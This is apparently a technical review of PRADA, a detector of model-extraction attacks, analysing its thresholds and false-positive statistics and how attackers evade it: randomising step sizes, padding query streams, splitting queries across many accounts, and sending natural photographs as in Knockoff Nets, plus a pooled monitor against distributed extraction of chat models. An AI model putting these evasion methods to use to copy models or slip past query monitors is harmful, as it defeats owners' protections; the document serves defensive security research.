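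The result for Jacobian augmentation on signs is harder to explain. If the reported count is exact, the alarm at query 430 would have come on the last seed, before any synthetic query. Yet T-RND and COLOR also began with 430 seeds and raised no alarm at that point, even at a threshold of 0.94. All the published counts are multiples of ten, so rounding may obscure a few synthetic queries, but a few new distances among 387 should barely change $W$. Perhaps this run's seeds included several near-identical photographs, since GTSRB has up to 30 of each physical sign. Juuti and colleagues give one count per attack and threshold and don't report variation across repeated runs, so the cause remains uncertain.

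The Tramèr attack sends 5,000 queries without an alarm partly because its first phase consists of uniformly random images, and Juuti and colleagues counted clients who send such images as benign when they measured false positives. This phase uses a quarter of the attacker's query budget. With the 102,400 queries of the main experiments, it would contain 25,600 random images, so the replay must have used a shorter version of the attack.

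The delay does little harm to the owner of an image classifier, because the attack progresses slowly. On their conference slides, Juuti and colleagues estimated that it would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed against deep networks of this size.

### What the attacker has when the alarm comes

Even an early alarm can come after much of the copying is done. In attacks that start from natural images, the attacker has already labelled these seed images by then and can train on them. Juuti and colleagues suggest estimating the substitute's quality at detection from the results without synthetic queries.

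| Target and attack | Agreement, seeds only | Agreement, full attack | Targeted transferability, seeds only | Targeted transferability, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Papernot | 40.0% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Digits, T-RND | 82.9% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| Signs, Papernot | 4.8% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| Signs, T-RND | 32.0% | 47.6% | 16.9% | 84.8% |
| Signs, COLOR | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.9% | 27.5% |

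The full attacks used about 100,000 queries on digits and 110,000 on signs. On digits, if T-RND stops at the alarm, the attacker's substitute disagrees with the target on roughly 17% of test images instead of 2%. This makes the substitute much less useful for selling predictions, though the attacker has still learned a lot from 100 images. The alarm is more effective against targeted transferability, which it limits to about a sixth of what the full attack achieves.

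The gap between 40.0% and 82.9% comes from training rather than the queries. Papernot's recipe fixes the learning rate and trains for only ten passes over the data. Juuti and colleagues instead tried many settings on the seeds and kept those that worked best in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. An attacker can do this offline, where no query monitor can detect it. Better training therefore leaves the attacker with a better copy of the model even if PRADA raises its alarm at the same query.

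Agreement rises further with more seeds. With 50 natural images per class and no synthetic ones, it was 93% on digits and 47% on signs. For signs, 2,150 real photographs did about as well as 110,000 queries with T-RND. The benign clients in PRADA's evaluation also sent natural digits and signs, so the detector is unlikely to flag an attacker who sends only natural images.

In the traffic-sign attack, the alarm comes too late to stop someone who only wants a sign misread and doesn't care as what. After just 215 queries, using five seed photographs per class, the model already misclassified 91% of non-targeted adversarial examples. These examples altered pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which people may notice, so the figure does not show that subtler changes would work as well.

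### What "all prior attacks" covers

Juuti and colleagues concluded that their method detected all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives. The prior attacks they replayed on deep networks were Papernot's and Tramèr's. The method missed T-RND on the sign classifier at a threshold of 0.87, but this doesn't contradict their claim because T-RND was their own attack. There were no false positives partly because they set the thresholds low enough to avoid them.

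The replay also left out some strategies from the earlier papers. Tramèr and colleagues had proposed three ways to copy a neural network: querying random points, line search, and repeatedly picking the points where the substitute's predictions are least certain. Juuti and colleagues replayed line search, which they considered stronger than random points, and noted that the published code didn't include the third method.

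In the original experiments, however, neither of the more elaborate methods improved much on random points, which produced substitutes that matched the targets on over 99% of test inputs after about 108,000 queries per model. Those networks had at most 2,225 parameters, compared with 486,011 in the digit model. An owner of such a small model can't infer from the replay that PRADA would stop this attack, because it treats random queries to an image classifier as benign.

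Later papers describe PRADA's scope more narrowly than "all prior attacks". Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, say it applies only to attackers who perturb samples from the target's own domain or combine them linearly. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, say it is effective against Jacobian augmentation but that such attacks produce much less accurate copies than newer ones. That criticism fits the traffic-sign results better than the digit results, where Papernot's attack reached 95.1% agreement once Juuti and colleagues gave it enough queries.

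Even within this narrower scope, detection depends on the attacker using a fixed step size, $\lambda$, which the attacker can change. Papernot and colleagues tried other step sizes and found that the substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%. In one test, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 did reduce the transferability of adversarial examples from 22% to 11%. But an attacker who only wants to copy predictions could draw a new $\lambda$ for each image, say between 0.05 and 0.15. Before clipping, the distances on digits would then range from 1.4 to 4.2 instead of clustering at 2.8.

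## Traffic signs: one threshold for benign sequences and large-step attacks

An attacker can also get past the distance test by taking larger steps. T-RND did so on the traffic-sign classifier, although Juuti and colleagues had not designed it to avoid detection. PRADA missed the attack at detection thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90, and caught it after 440 queries at 0.94. The owner of a sign classifier can't simply choose 0.94, because at that threshold PRADA also raises many false alarms when a car photographs one road sign after another.

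### The large step

The name T-RND is short for "targeted random". Each of the attack's $k$ small steps towards a randomly chosen class $r$ has the form

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\lambda}{k} \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L(F'(x),\, r)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is low when the substitute $F'$ confidently assigns the image to class $r$. The total change to any pixel is at most $\lambda$. Juuti and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 64/255 of the brightness range, about two and a half times the step in Papernot's attack.

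Juuti and colleagues chose the larger step because it gave better adversarial examples. On traffic signs, increasing the step from 25.5/255 to 64/255 raised targeted transferability from 76% to 85% and lowered agreement from 51% to 48%. An attacker who wants the target to read a particular wrong sign therefore does better with the step that evades PRADA, although the paper warns that choosing a step size to evade PRADA may degrade the stolen model.

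### Why its distances looked natural

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a full step of 64/255 moves a sign image at most $0.251 \times \sqrt{3072} = 13.9$, compared with 5.5 for Papernot's step. Two photographs of the same sign would also be 13.9 apart if one were lighter throughout by a quarter of the brightness range, which sun and shade can easily cause. Juuti and colleagues explain that the detector missed the attack because the large distances between synthetic images happened to fit the distribution of distances between natural ones.

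The target's labels probably also made T-RND harder to detect on signs, because PRADA compares a synthetic image with its parent only if both get the same label. With five seeds per class, non-targeted changes of up to 64/255 altered the target's label for 91% of signs but only about 20% of digits. T-RND pushes images towards a chosen class, so its own rates may differ, but the gap between signs and digits is large. On signs, PRADA would then have compared most synthetic images with photographs of some other sign, giving distances much like those of new natural photographs. On digits, most synthetic images would have kept their label and produced the usual spike, and PRADA detected T-RND there after 130 queries.

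$W$ depends on the position of a spike as well as its size. Suppose that natural distances are normally distributed and that a fifth of a client's distances come from synthetic images and are all equal. The large-sample formula gives a $W$ of 0.94 if the spike is 2.5 standard deviations below the natural average, and 0.98 if it is at the average. If half of the distances are synthetic, $W$ is 0.80 for the lower spike and, after PRADA removes outliers, about 0.87 for the spike at the average. A spike in the middle of the natural distances can therefore make up half of the record before $W$ falls to the lowest threshold in the paper. In practice, synthetic distances have some spread, which keeps $W$ higher.

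This makes the quick detection at 0.94 look odd. The attacker's 430 seeds supply 387 distances, and at most ten more could have been added by the alarm at query 440. Even if all ten were 2.5 standard deviations below the average, they would lower $W$ by only about 0.005 in an otherwise normal sample. So $W$ must have been close to 0.94 before the first synthetic query. COLOR, whose distances are quite different, also triggered its alarm at query 440.

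The seeds are the likely reason. Juuti and colleagues drew them from 2,580 photographs set aside for attackers. With 30 photographs per physical sign, that would be about 86 signs, or two for each of the 43 classes. Ten seeds from one class would then include several pictures of the same sign, with short distances between them and longer distances to pictures of the other sign. An attacker with photographs of ten different signs per class might start with a higher $W$ and take longer to detect.

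### A car approaching a sign

Honest clients can send the same kind of pictures. Juuti and colleagues simulated a self-driving car approaching one sign after another, using 207 sequences from the GTSRB validation set. Each sequence has 30 photographs of one sign, taken from decreasing distances. They sent all 6,210 photographs to the sign classifier and repeated the test five times, with the sequences in a different random order each time.

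Pictures in the same sequence are close together, while pictures from different sequences are far apart. This alone would not necessarily lower $W$. If the target labels every picture correctly, the first pictures of new signs provide only 164 of the 6,167 distances (2.7%). PRADA would discard most of these 164 as outliers if the other distances were nearly the same.

The minimum distances in a benign sequence of traffic sign pictures aren't normally distributed, partly because of which pictures PRADA stores. It stores the first picture of a sign but not the next few, which are too close to it. As the car approaches, each picture differs more from the stored one, so the minimum distance rises until a picture is far enough away for PRADA to store it too. The distance then drops and begins to rise again. A blurred picture taken from far away may also get the wrong label, which gives it a long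 distance to the images of another class. The distribution therefore has many short distances and a long tail, and Juuti and colleagues describe it as "more scattered" than a normal one.

The car's distances can be roughly modeled by an exponential distribution, in which short values are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. For this distribution, $W$ is about 0.82 in a large sample, or about 0.88 after PRADA removes the outliers. The car's distances won't be exactly exponential, but the figure is consistent with the experiment, in which the sign classifier needed a threshold as low as 0.87 to avoid false alarms.

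| Threshold for signs ($\delta$) | T-RND | False positive rate, per chunk of 50 queries | Car sequences included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | missed | 0.0% | yes |
| 0.90 | missed | 0.6% | yes |
| 0.94 | caught after 440 queries | 0.1% | no |

The false positive rates need to be read alongside the last column. For a fixed group of clients, raising $\delta$ can only add alarms. The rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1% as the threshold goes from 0.90 to 0.94 because Juuti and colleagues left out the car sequences at 0.94, as an asterisk in their table indicates. They say in the text that this threshold triggers a large number of false positives on those sequences. None of the three thresholds detects T-RND without also raising false alarms on the car sequences, and Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA perhaps can't be deployed reliably in every scenario.

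The 0.6% false alarm rate is an average over four kinds of client, which sent German signs, Belgian signs, random noise and car sequences. If all the false alarms at the 0.90 threshold came from the car sequences, their rate would be about 2.4%.

A false alarm would also be unusually harmful in a car. Blocking the client would stop the car from reading signs, and deliberately returning a less likely class would make it misread them.

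### What the false positive rate counts

Juuti and colleagues measured false positives by simulating clients who each sent 6,000 images picked at random from one source. The digit classifier received MNIST digits, US postal digits and random noise, and the sign classifier received German signs, Belgian signs and random noise. Each of these six combinations had five clients, for a total of 30, not counting the car sequences. The team split each client's stream into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted a chunk as a false positive if PRADA raised at least one alarm in it.

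The detector must have kept its record from one chunk to the next, because a 50-query chunk can't provide the 101 distances the test requires. The first two chunks of each stream, 60 of the 3,600 in total, therefore can't contain an alarm. A third of the chunks come from clients who sent random noise, and these are weak evidence about real customers.

The continuous record also makes the chunks highly dependent on each other. By the hundredth chunk, the 50 newest distances are about 1% of the list, so $W$ is nearly the same as it was one chunk earlier. A client well above the threshold will almost certainly stay above it in the next chunk, so counting the two chunks as separate successes counts nearly the same data twice.

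How much zero alarms can prove depends on how many independent trials there were. If each trial has a probability $q$ of a false alarm, the probability of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

| What counts as one trial | Trials | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A chunk, both classifiers | 3,600 | 0.08% of chunks |
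| A client, both classifiers | 30 | 10% of clients |
| A client of the sign classifier, counting each car run | 20 | 14% of clients |
| A client of one kind, such as senders of Belgian signs | 5 | 45% of clients |

The first row would hold only if chunks were independent. The others are more realistic but still too favourable, because the clients' queries overlap. Two clients who each pick 6,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits share about 3,600 of them, and the five car runs contain exactly the same photographs. The team also set $\delta$ low enough that none of these clients triggered an alarm, then reported the rate on the same clients. The experiment therefore shows that such a threshold exists for these datasets, but not that the next thousand customers would pass.

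For an owner who blocks accounts, the share of clients flagged also matters more than the share of chunks flagged. At a threshold of 0.94, PRADA flagged 0.1% of the 1,800 chunks from 15 clients, which is one or two chunks. They came from one or two clients, so PRADA flagged 7% or 13% of the clients at some point. If instead one client had fallen below the threshold as soon as testing began and stayed there, all 118 of its testable chunks would have been flagged, and the rate per chunk would have been 6.6%. In both cases a single honest client could be the only one blocked, even though the rates per chunk differ by a factor of more than 60.

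The rate per client also grows with the length of the stream, because each additional query can raise an alarm. For the same reason, the PRADA rates per chunk aren't comparable with the 3% to 7% that *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports for text, which are rates per window of traffic.

### Choosing the threshold

Juuti and colleagues propose a training period in which only benign clients use the model and the detector runs without acting on its alarms. The owner then sets $\delta$ to the lowest $W$ that any client reached at any tested query, which is the highest threshold that would have caused no false alarm.

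The owner needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold this way, but the most unusual client determines it for all the others. If the owner calibrates on people who upload single photographs of signs, $\delta$ might be near 0.94 and PRADA would catch T-RND. Adding one car to these clients would lower $\delta$ to about 0.87, and PRADA would miss the attack. A longer training period can lower the threshold but not raise it.

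If future clients resemble those in the training period, the owner can estimate the remaining risk of false alarms from the number of training clients, $n$. A new client is equally likely to hold any rank when all $n + 1$ are ordered by their lowest $W$, so the chance that it falls below all the earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$. With 20 training clients, about 5% of new honest clients would trigger an alarm. To get this down to 0.1%, the owner needs 999.

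*HODA* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, tested PRADA on a scale closer to this. It simulated 10,000 benign clients and counted false positives per client. The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The thresholds kept false alarms to between one and five clients in 10,000. Among the attacks was T-RND, under the name JBRAND and with the same step of 64/255:

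| Target | Queries per client | $\delta$ | T-RND clients detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.818 | 0% | 0.494 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.973 | 94.2% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.550 | 0% | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.953 | 73.5% | 0.995 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign client, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the two cases with no detections, the low threshold is only part of the problem, because no other threshold would have separated attackers from benign clients well. The sampling may have contributed, because *HODA* drew each attacker's queries at random from 50,000 attack images. A short stream could therefore contain few synthetic images together with their parents, and PRADA can measure the short distance between an image and its parent only when both are present.

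In the last row, an AUC of 0.995 means that attackers and benign clients hardly overlap, but PRADA still misses more than a quarter of the attackers. This is because the rule against false alarms requires a threshold loose enough to avoid flagging the few most unusual benign clients.

The thresholds also vary widely with the length of the stream. On CIFAR-10, the threshold must be as low as 0.818 to avoid flagging honest clients after 100 queries, but 0.973 is low enough after 500. The early value is probably lower because the detector has stored few images per class, which makes the minimum distances erratic. PRADA uses a single $\delta$ for streams of any length and tests after every query, so an owner who calibrates strictly would have to use the low value throughout. A threshold that rises with the number of queries would avoid this, but detection would still be weak early in an attack.

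Calibration also assumes that customers won't start using the model in new ways. Pal and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with their detector, VarDetect, which compares a client's latest 100 queries with the target's training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. They trained the classifier on half of the sign classes and treated clients who sent signs from the other half as benign. A threshold of 0.25 accepted clients who sent familiar signs but flagged those who sent unfamiliar ones. At 0.5, VarDetect accepted both groups and still caught the three attacks in the comparison. An owner who calibrated only on familiar signs would have had no reason to prefer 0.5, and would have flagged the first customer from a country with different signs. VarDetect did have a threshold that separated all the benign clients from the attacks, whereas PRADA had none in the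 published results for T-RND and the car.

The owner could use separate thresholds, such as 0.87 for cars and 0.94 for people who upload single photographs. Juuti and colleagues say that $\delta$ depends on how clients use the model. Separate thresholds would work if the owner can verify the type of client, for instance because the model runs inside the car. On a public API, an attacker could register as a maker of car software and get the lower threshold.

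The training period must also be free of attacks. If someone runs T-RND during this period, the owner will treat the attack's distances as normal variation and set $\delta$ below the attack's $W$. Juuti and colleagues assume that this condition is met. A company can easily meet it by using its own test drivers, but it is harder to meet with the first customers of a public service.

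## The cost of padding a query stream or dividing it between accounts

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can evade it without changing the attack queries. PRADA tests all of a client's distances together, so adding queries that don't help train the substitute model can make the distances look normally distributed again. The attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts, so that each has only a short list of distances. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged both evasions and estimated how many extra queries padding would take.

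### Padding

The estimate assumes an attacker who knows the whole algorithm, including the detection threshold $\delta$. Juuti and colleagues calculated how many extra distances would keep $W$ at or above $\delta$ for each attack:

| Target | Attack | Useful queries | Extra queries | Extra per useful query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 |
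| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 |
| Signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 |
| Signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 |
| Signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 |
| Signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 |

If the provider charges per query, padding makes these attacks 4 to 11 times as expensive. T-RND needs the least padding on both targets, probably because its distances are less regular to begin with. Its figure for signs assumes a threshold of 0.94. At the lower threshold needed for cars, T-RND passes the test without padding.

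On a fixed query budget, an attack that doubles its image set every round loses only a few rounds if it needs ten times as many queries. If the ratio for Papernot's attack on digits stayed the same in longer attacks, a budget of 102,400 queries would cover six rounds instead of ten.

Juuti and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they added numbers to the list of distances without making queries that would produce them. The target must assign a real padding query to a suitable class, and the query's nearest stored neighbour in that class must be at a suitable distance. PRADA may also store the query, which changes the distances of later ones. The team tried several simple ways of making real images that met these conditions, but none of the methods they list evaded detection. One attempt stalled after about 50 images, when finding another acceptable image meant searching thousands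 of candidates.

The bound applies only to an attacker who leaves the useful queries unchanged. An attacker who varies the step size changes the distances between those queries directly and might need less padding. The counts also may not be the smallest possible. The COLOR figure on signs is exactly twice the T-RND figure, which suggests that the simulation added distances in whole multiples and did not search for the minimum.

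*FDINet* (2023) repeats the test with real images, but against its own detector. That detector compares how a query and known training images activate the target's inner layers, then takes a vote over a batch of queries. Hiding 50,000 attack queries took between 75,025 and 240,634 benign images, or 1.5 to 4.8 per attack query. (The paper's overhead percentages, roughly 250% to 580%, are higher because they include the original queries.) Padding with real images can therefore work against a voting detector, but it's an odd choice for an attacker, because someone with 75,000 suitable images could train a substitute on the target's answers to those and skip the synthetic queries.

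### Dividing

Dividing a stream between accounts requires no extra queries. PRADA starts testing a client only after it has collected 101 distances, so an account that sends only 100 queries can never raise an alarm. The 1,600-query attack on digits can be divided between 16 such accounts. Padding the same attack takes 14,274 extra queries, so dividing it is cheaper if each of the 15 additional accounts costs less than about 950 queries. The full attack of 102,400 queries would need 1,024 accounts.

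Juuti and colleagues don't estimate what the accounts would cost. On a free service, opening another account may require only an email address. If the model runs inside a phone or a car, an attacker has to buy another device for each additional client, so PRADA's limitation matters much less.

Testing shorter lists would not solve the problem, because $W$ varies more in small samples. A $W$ below 0.96 is rare for 100 normally distributed distances, but by Royston's approximation it occurs 9% of the time with 50 and 54% of the time with 20. A detector that used this threshold and started testing at 20 distances would flag more than half of honest clients with normally distributed distances at its first test.

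Splitting queries between accounts also weakens the spike in an attacker's distances, because it separates synthetic images from the images they were made from. If the attacker assigns queries to 16 accounts at random, only about one synthetic image in 16 ends up in the same account as its parent. An account could therefore reach the 100-distance minimum and still show little of the spike.

Several experiments have confirmed the zero detection rate that the arithmetic predicts. In *FDINet*, the official PRADA code flagged no batches of 50 queries from any of six attacks on four image classifiers. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* reports a test on digits with the minimum lowered to 50 queries. PRADA flagged 46.2% of an attack's 2,500 queries when one client sent them all, but none when 400 clients sent six or seven each. In *FlowGuard*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested 200 generator-made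 images. PRADA detected 83% to 84% of them when they came from a single client and none when 100 clients sent two each. They ran each condition only once, but repetition couldn't change the zeros, because a test that never starts can't raise an alarm. The single-client rates are less certain evidence about the original detector, because PRADA with its usual minimum would raise no alarm during the first half of a 200-query stream. The team must have started the test earlier or, once an alarm was raised, counted the earlier queries as detected.

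### Putting the accounts back together

An owner could keep one list of distances for all clients. In the digit experiment in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, this pooled version of PRADA flagged 83.1% of the attack queries spread over 400 clients, with no false alarms. But when benign queries made up 99% of the traffic, only about 1% of the flagged queries came from the attack, which is no better than flagging every query. A normality test on a pooled list gives one result for all the traffic, so it can't identify the accounts responsible.

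*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that pooling users' queries in a global log for PRADA would create a side channel, letting one user learn about other users' queries from the detector's behaviour.

*FDINet* instead compares accounts in pairs, and it identified colluding pairs with over 91% accuracy on a simulated platform of 100 clients. But each client had sent 50,000 queries, far more than an attacker needs to send from any one account. The method links two accounts when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them, so with short records it would often link accounts simply because there was too little data to tell them apart.

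### A pooled monitor on real chat traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, published in October 2026, tests pooling on text. It uses WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treats each anonymised internet address as an account. The simulated attacker's 50 accounts replace ordinary ones in a week's traffic. Together they send about 1,640 prompts, or about 33 each, so none sends more than a typical user.

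The pooled monitor embeds every message and summarises each account's messages as a topic fingerprint. It then adjusts the fingerprints for what users asked in the previous four weeks and looks for a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction. It raises an alarm if the group is more distinctive than nearly all the groups it found in earlier benign weeks.

The monitor was developed on one set of weeks, then tested without changes on 17 later ones. Three versions caught 86%, 97% and 100% of campaigns that sent prompts from MetaMathQA, a dataset of generated mathematics problems. Each version raised false alarms in just under 2% of benign traffic windows.

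The tests that scored accounts one at a time ran only on the development weeks. They caught at most 1% of the mathematics campaigns, while one of the pooled versions caught 93% in the same comparison. Loosening the threshold would not have made them usable, since they already raised false alarms in 5% to 8% of benign windows. The pooled test from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, which scores windows of traffic that can mix accounts, caught 60% but raised false alarms in 11.6% of benign windows.

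These successes depend on the prompts' subject. In the development weeks, the version that caught 93% of the mathematics campaigns caught 62% of those using programming prompts and only 1% of those using Alpaca, a broad set of instructions. The monitor detects accounts that jointly shift towards an unusual topic, whatever their reason. When 3 or 10 benign accounts worked through a standard mathematics test, as a customer evaluating the model might, the same version flagged them in 87% to 88% of cases in the later weeks.

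Padding required fewer extra queries here than in the estimates for PRADA. With one natural prompt for every useful one, two of the three versions detected nothing in the later weeks. The third, which gives each account equal weight however far it deviates, still detected 50% to 57%. For a small student model that initially solved 3.5% of the test problems, using half of a fixed query budget for natural prompts reduced the improvement by 24% to 48%. It caused no measurable loss for a student that already had most of the skill.

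### What this implies for PRADA

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* cites PRADA as an example of monitoring accounts separately but did not run it, and none of the per-account monitors it did run was a distance normality test. The near-zero detection rates it reports therefore do not measure PRADA's performance.

PRADA would have missed the first weeks of these campaigns anyway, because an account sending 33 prompts a week reaches the 101 distances it needs only in the fourth week. By then the 50 accounts have sent nearly 5,000 prompts. The attacker would already have much of the benefit, since the small student improved by 10.4 percentage points after 3,000 mathematics prompts and by 15.9 after 10,000.

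It's less clear what would happen after the fourth week. The study's per-account tests ran but failed because each account looked ordinary. PRADA might fail for the same reason, but it examines the spacing of queries, which could be unusual even when their topics are not. It would also need adapting, because chat prompts don't come with the predicted classes that PRADA uses to choose its comparisons. The pooled monitor's success doesn't show that a pooled normality test would work on chat traffic, since the two test for different patterns.

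Even the pooled monitor is far from ready for a large provider. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of each monitored group, whereas 50 attacker accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, no detector in the study combined useful detection with an acceptable false alarm rate. Calibration was another weakness, as it is for PRADA. A campaign that grew gradually during the calibration weeks reduced the best version's detection rate from 98% to 32%.

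Real campaigns differ widely in how many queries they send per account. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, enough for PRADA's test to start. A later campaign described in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 56 per account, too few for the test to start. The study did not simulate such relays, but it proves that if their traffic follows the same distribution as that of a common group of ordinary users, no monitor that sees only queries can reliably catch them without also flagging those users.

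## Knockoff Nets: why natural images pass the test

An attacker with enough ordinary photographs doesn't need the padding and extra accounts that help hide synthetic queries. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers by sending them pictures from public datasets, many of them unrelated to the classifiers' tasks. None of these queries is a modified copy of another, so they lack the regular spacing that exposes Jacobian augmentation.

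### Copying a classifier with unrelated photographs

The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a large public collection. Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a part of OpenImages, with 550,000 photographs from Flickr.
2. The attacker picks photographs at random, never the same one twice, sends them to the target and stores the probability it returns for every class.
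3. The attacker takes a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet and continues its training on the stored answers, a procedure known as fine-tuning.

In the last step, the training loss for a photograph $x$ is the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{k} F_k(x)\,\log F'_k(x)$$

It is smallest when the substitute $F'$ gives every class $k$ the same probability as the target $F$. The full probabilities make even irrelevant photographs informative. If the attacker sends a picture of a teapot to a bird classifier, the target has to divide its confidence among 200 species, and the division reflects the shapes and colours it associates with each. The pre-trained network already detects shapes and colours, so it mainly has to learn how the target connects them to its classes.

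With 60,000 random ImageNet photographs per target, the substitutes scored as follows on the targets' own test images:

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Ratio | Classes that are also ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 78.8% | 75.4% | 0.96 | 42% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 0.89 | 1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 0.89 | 15% |
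| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0.82 | 0% |

OpenImages did about as well, with ratios that differed by at most 0.04. The copy of the eye-disease classifier was the weakest, but guessing would score only 20% because the five grades are equally common in the test set.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which uses the target's predictions to choose which categories of photograph to send next. It favours categories for which those predictions are confident and varied, and those for which the copy's predictions still differ from the target's. This raised the bird copy's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.1% with OpenImages, but lowered the eye-disease copy's accuracy from 47.7% to 44.6% with ImageNet. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from random photographs.

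Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces. This time the photographs had to contain faces, because the service returns nothing for a picture without one. They reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance with queries that cost $30 in total. Similar services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so an attack with 100,000 queries would cost $100 to $200.

### What the attack depends on

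Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category, and added two targets:

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 |
| German traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 |
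| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 |

The result for traffic signs is much better than anything in the PRADA paper, where the best synthetic attack reached 62.5% agreement. Much of the difference comes from the target classifier, which in this table was itself a fine-tuned ImageNet network but in the PRADA paper was trained from scratch. Juuti and colleagues had objected that attacks of this kind benefit from correlations between pre-trained models.

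Atli and colleagues tested this with the five-layer sign classifier from the PRADA paper. The target's accuracy was 91.5% and the substitute's fell to 54.5%, so the objection was largely right. But 54.5% falls between the agreement scores of the two attacks that Juuti and colleagues built, although accuracy and agreement are different measures. The attacker used ImageNet and needed no seed samples of traffic signs.

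When the target is pre-trained, the substitute doesn't need to share its architecture. A substitute with a different architecture, also pre-trained on ImageNet, reached 90.1% on signs.

*HODA* compares the attacks at 50,000 queries each. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Papernot's attack reached 41% agreement and T-RND 44%, while Knockoff Nets reached 81% with CIFAR-100 images. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the two synthetic attacks stayed below 20%, and Knockoff Nets reached up to 65%. An attacker who wants to copy predictions would therefore prefer photographs even without a detector to evade.

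The image collection has to be varied. When Atli and colleagues sent pictures of retinas to the other four targets, the substitutes were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. Even ImageNet covers some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 classifier rarely labelled ImageNet photographs as deer or horses, and the substitute was weakest on those two classes.

Hiding the probabilities also weakens this attack more than those in the PRADA paper, where it reduced agreement by at most 3 percentage points. In separate runs, Atli and colleagues found that returning only the label reduced the substitute's accuracy from 68.5% to 41.9% on Caltech objects and from 54.8% to 18.0% on birds, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% on traffic signs. A label carries less of the available information when there are more classes, so hiding the probabilities helps most when the target has hundreds of classes. Orekondy and colleagues found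 a smaller loss on Caltech objects, where labels alone preserved 76% to 84% of the copy's accuracy. The five highest probabilities preserved 96%, so an owner who shows customers a short list of likely classes gets little protection.

### Why the distances look ordinary

Suppose an attacker sends random ImageNet photographs to a traffic sign classifier. The classifier has no class for "not a sign", so it labels a dog, a lamp and a lake as speed limit or stop signs. PRADA then compares each photograph with earlier ones that got the same label. Orekondy and colleagues found that when the attacker's image collection doesn't contain a class, the photographs given that label often have no sensible connection with it. PRADA therefore mostly measures distances between unrelated pictures.

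The attacker doesn't set these distances, so there is no fixed step to produce a spike. A rough calculation shows what determines them instead. Let $m$ be the average photograph in the collection. If two photographs $x$ and $y$ differ from $m$ in unrelated ways, then

$$\|x-y\|^2 \approx \|x-m\|^2 + \|y-m\|^2$$

The nearest stored photograph therefore tends to be a plain, low-contrast one close to $m$, and the minimum distance depends mainly on how far the new photograph is from $m$. In a large collection, that distance varies gradually from dull pictures to vivid ones, with most in between, so the minimum distances should form a single broad hump.

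The hump needn't be exactly normal to pass. Suppose it leans to one side and follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large sample, before PRADA removes outliers, $W$ approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$$

For $\sigma = 0.2$, meaning distances typically vary by about 20%, $W$ is 0.98. For $\sigma = 0.3$ it is 0.956, just below the 0.96 threshold for digits. A collection with very uneven contrast might therefore set off an alarm, but so would an honest client whose photographs have equally uneven contrast. An owner who calibrated on such clients would have to lower the threshold, and the attack would then pass the test.

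The attacker never sends the same photograph twice, so its list of distances has none of the zeros that repeated images might add to an honest client's list. In this respect, the attacker's stream is even more regular than an honest one.

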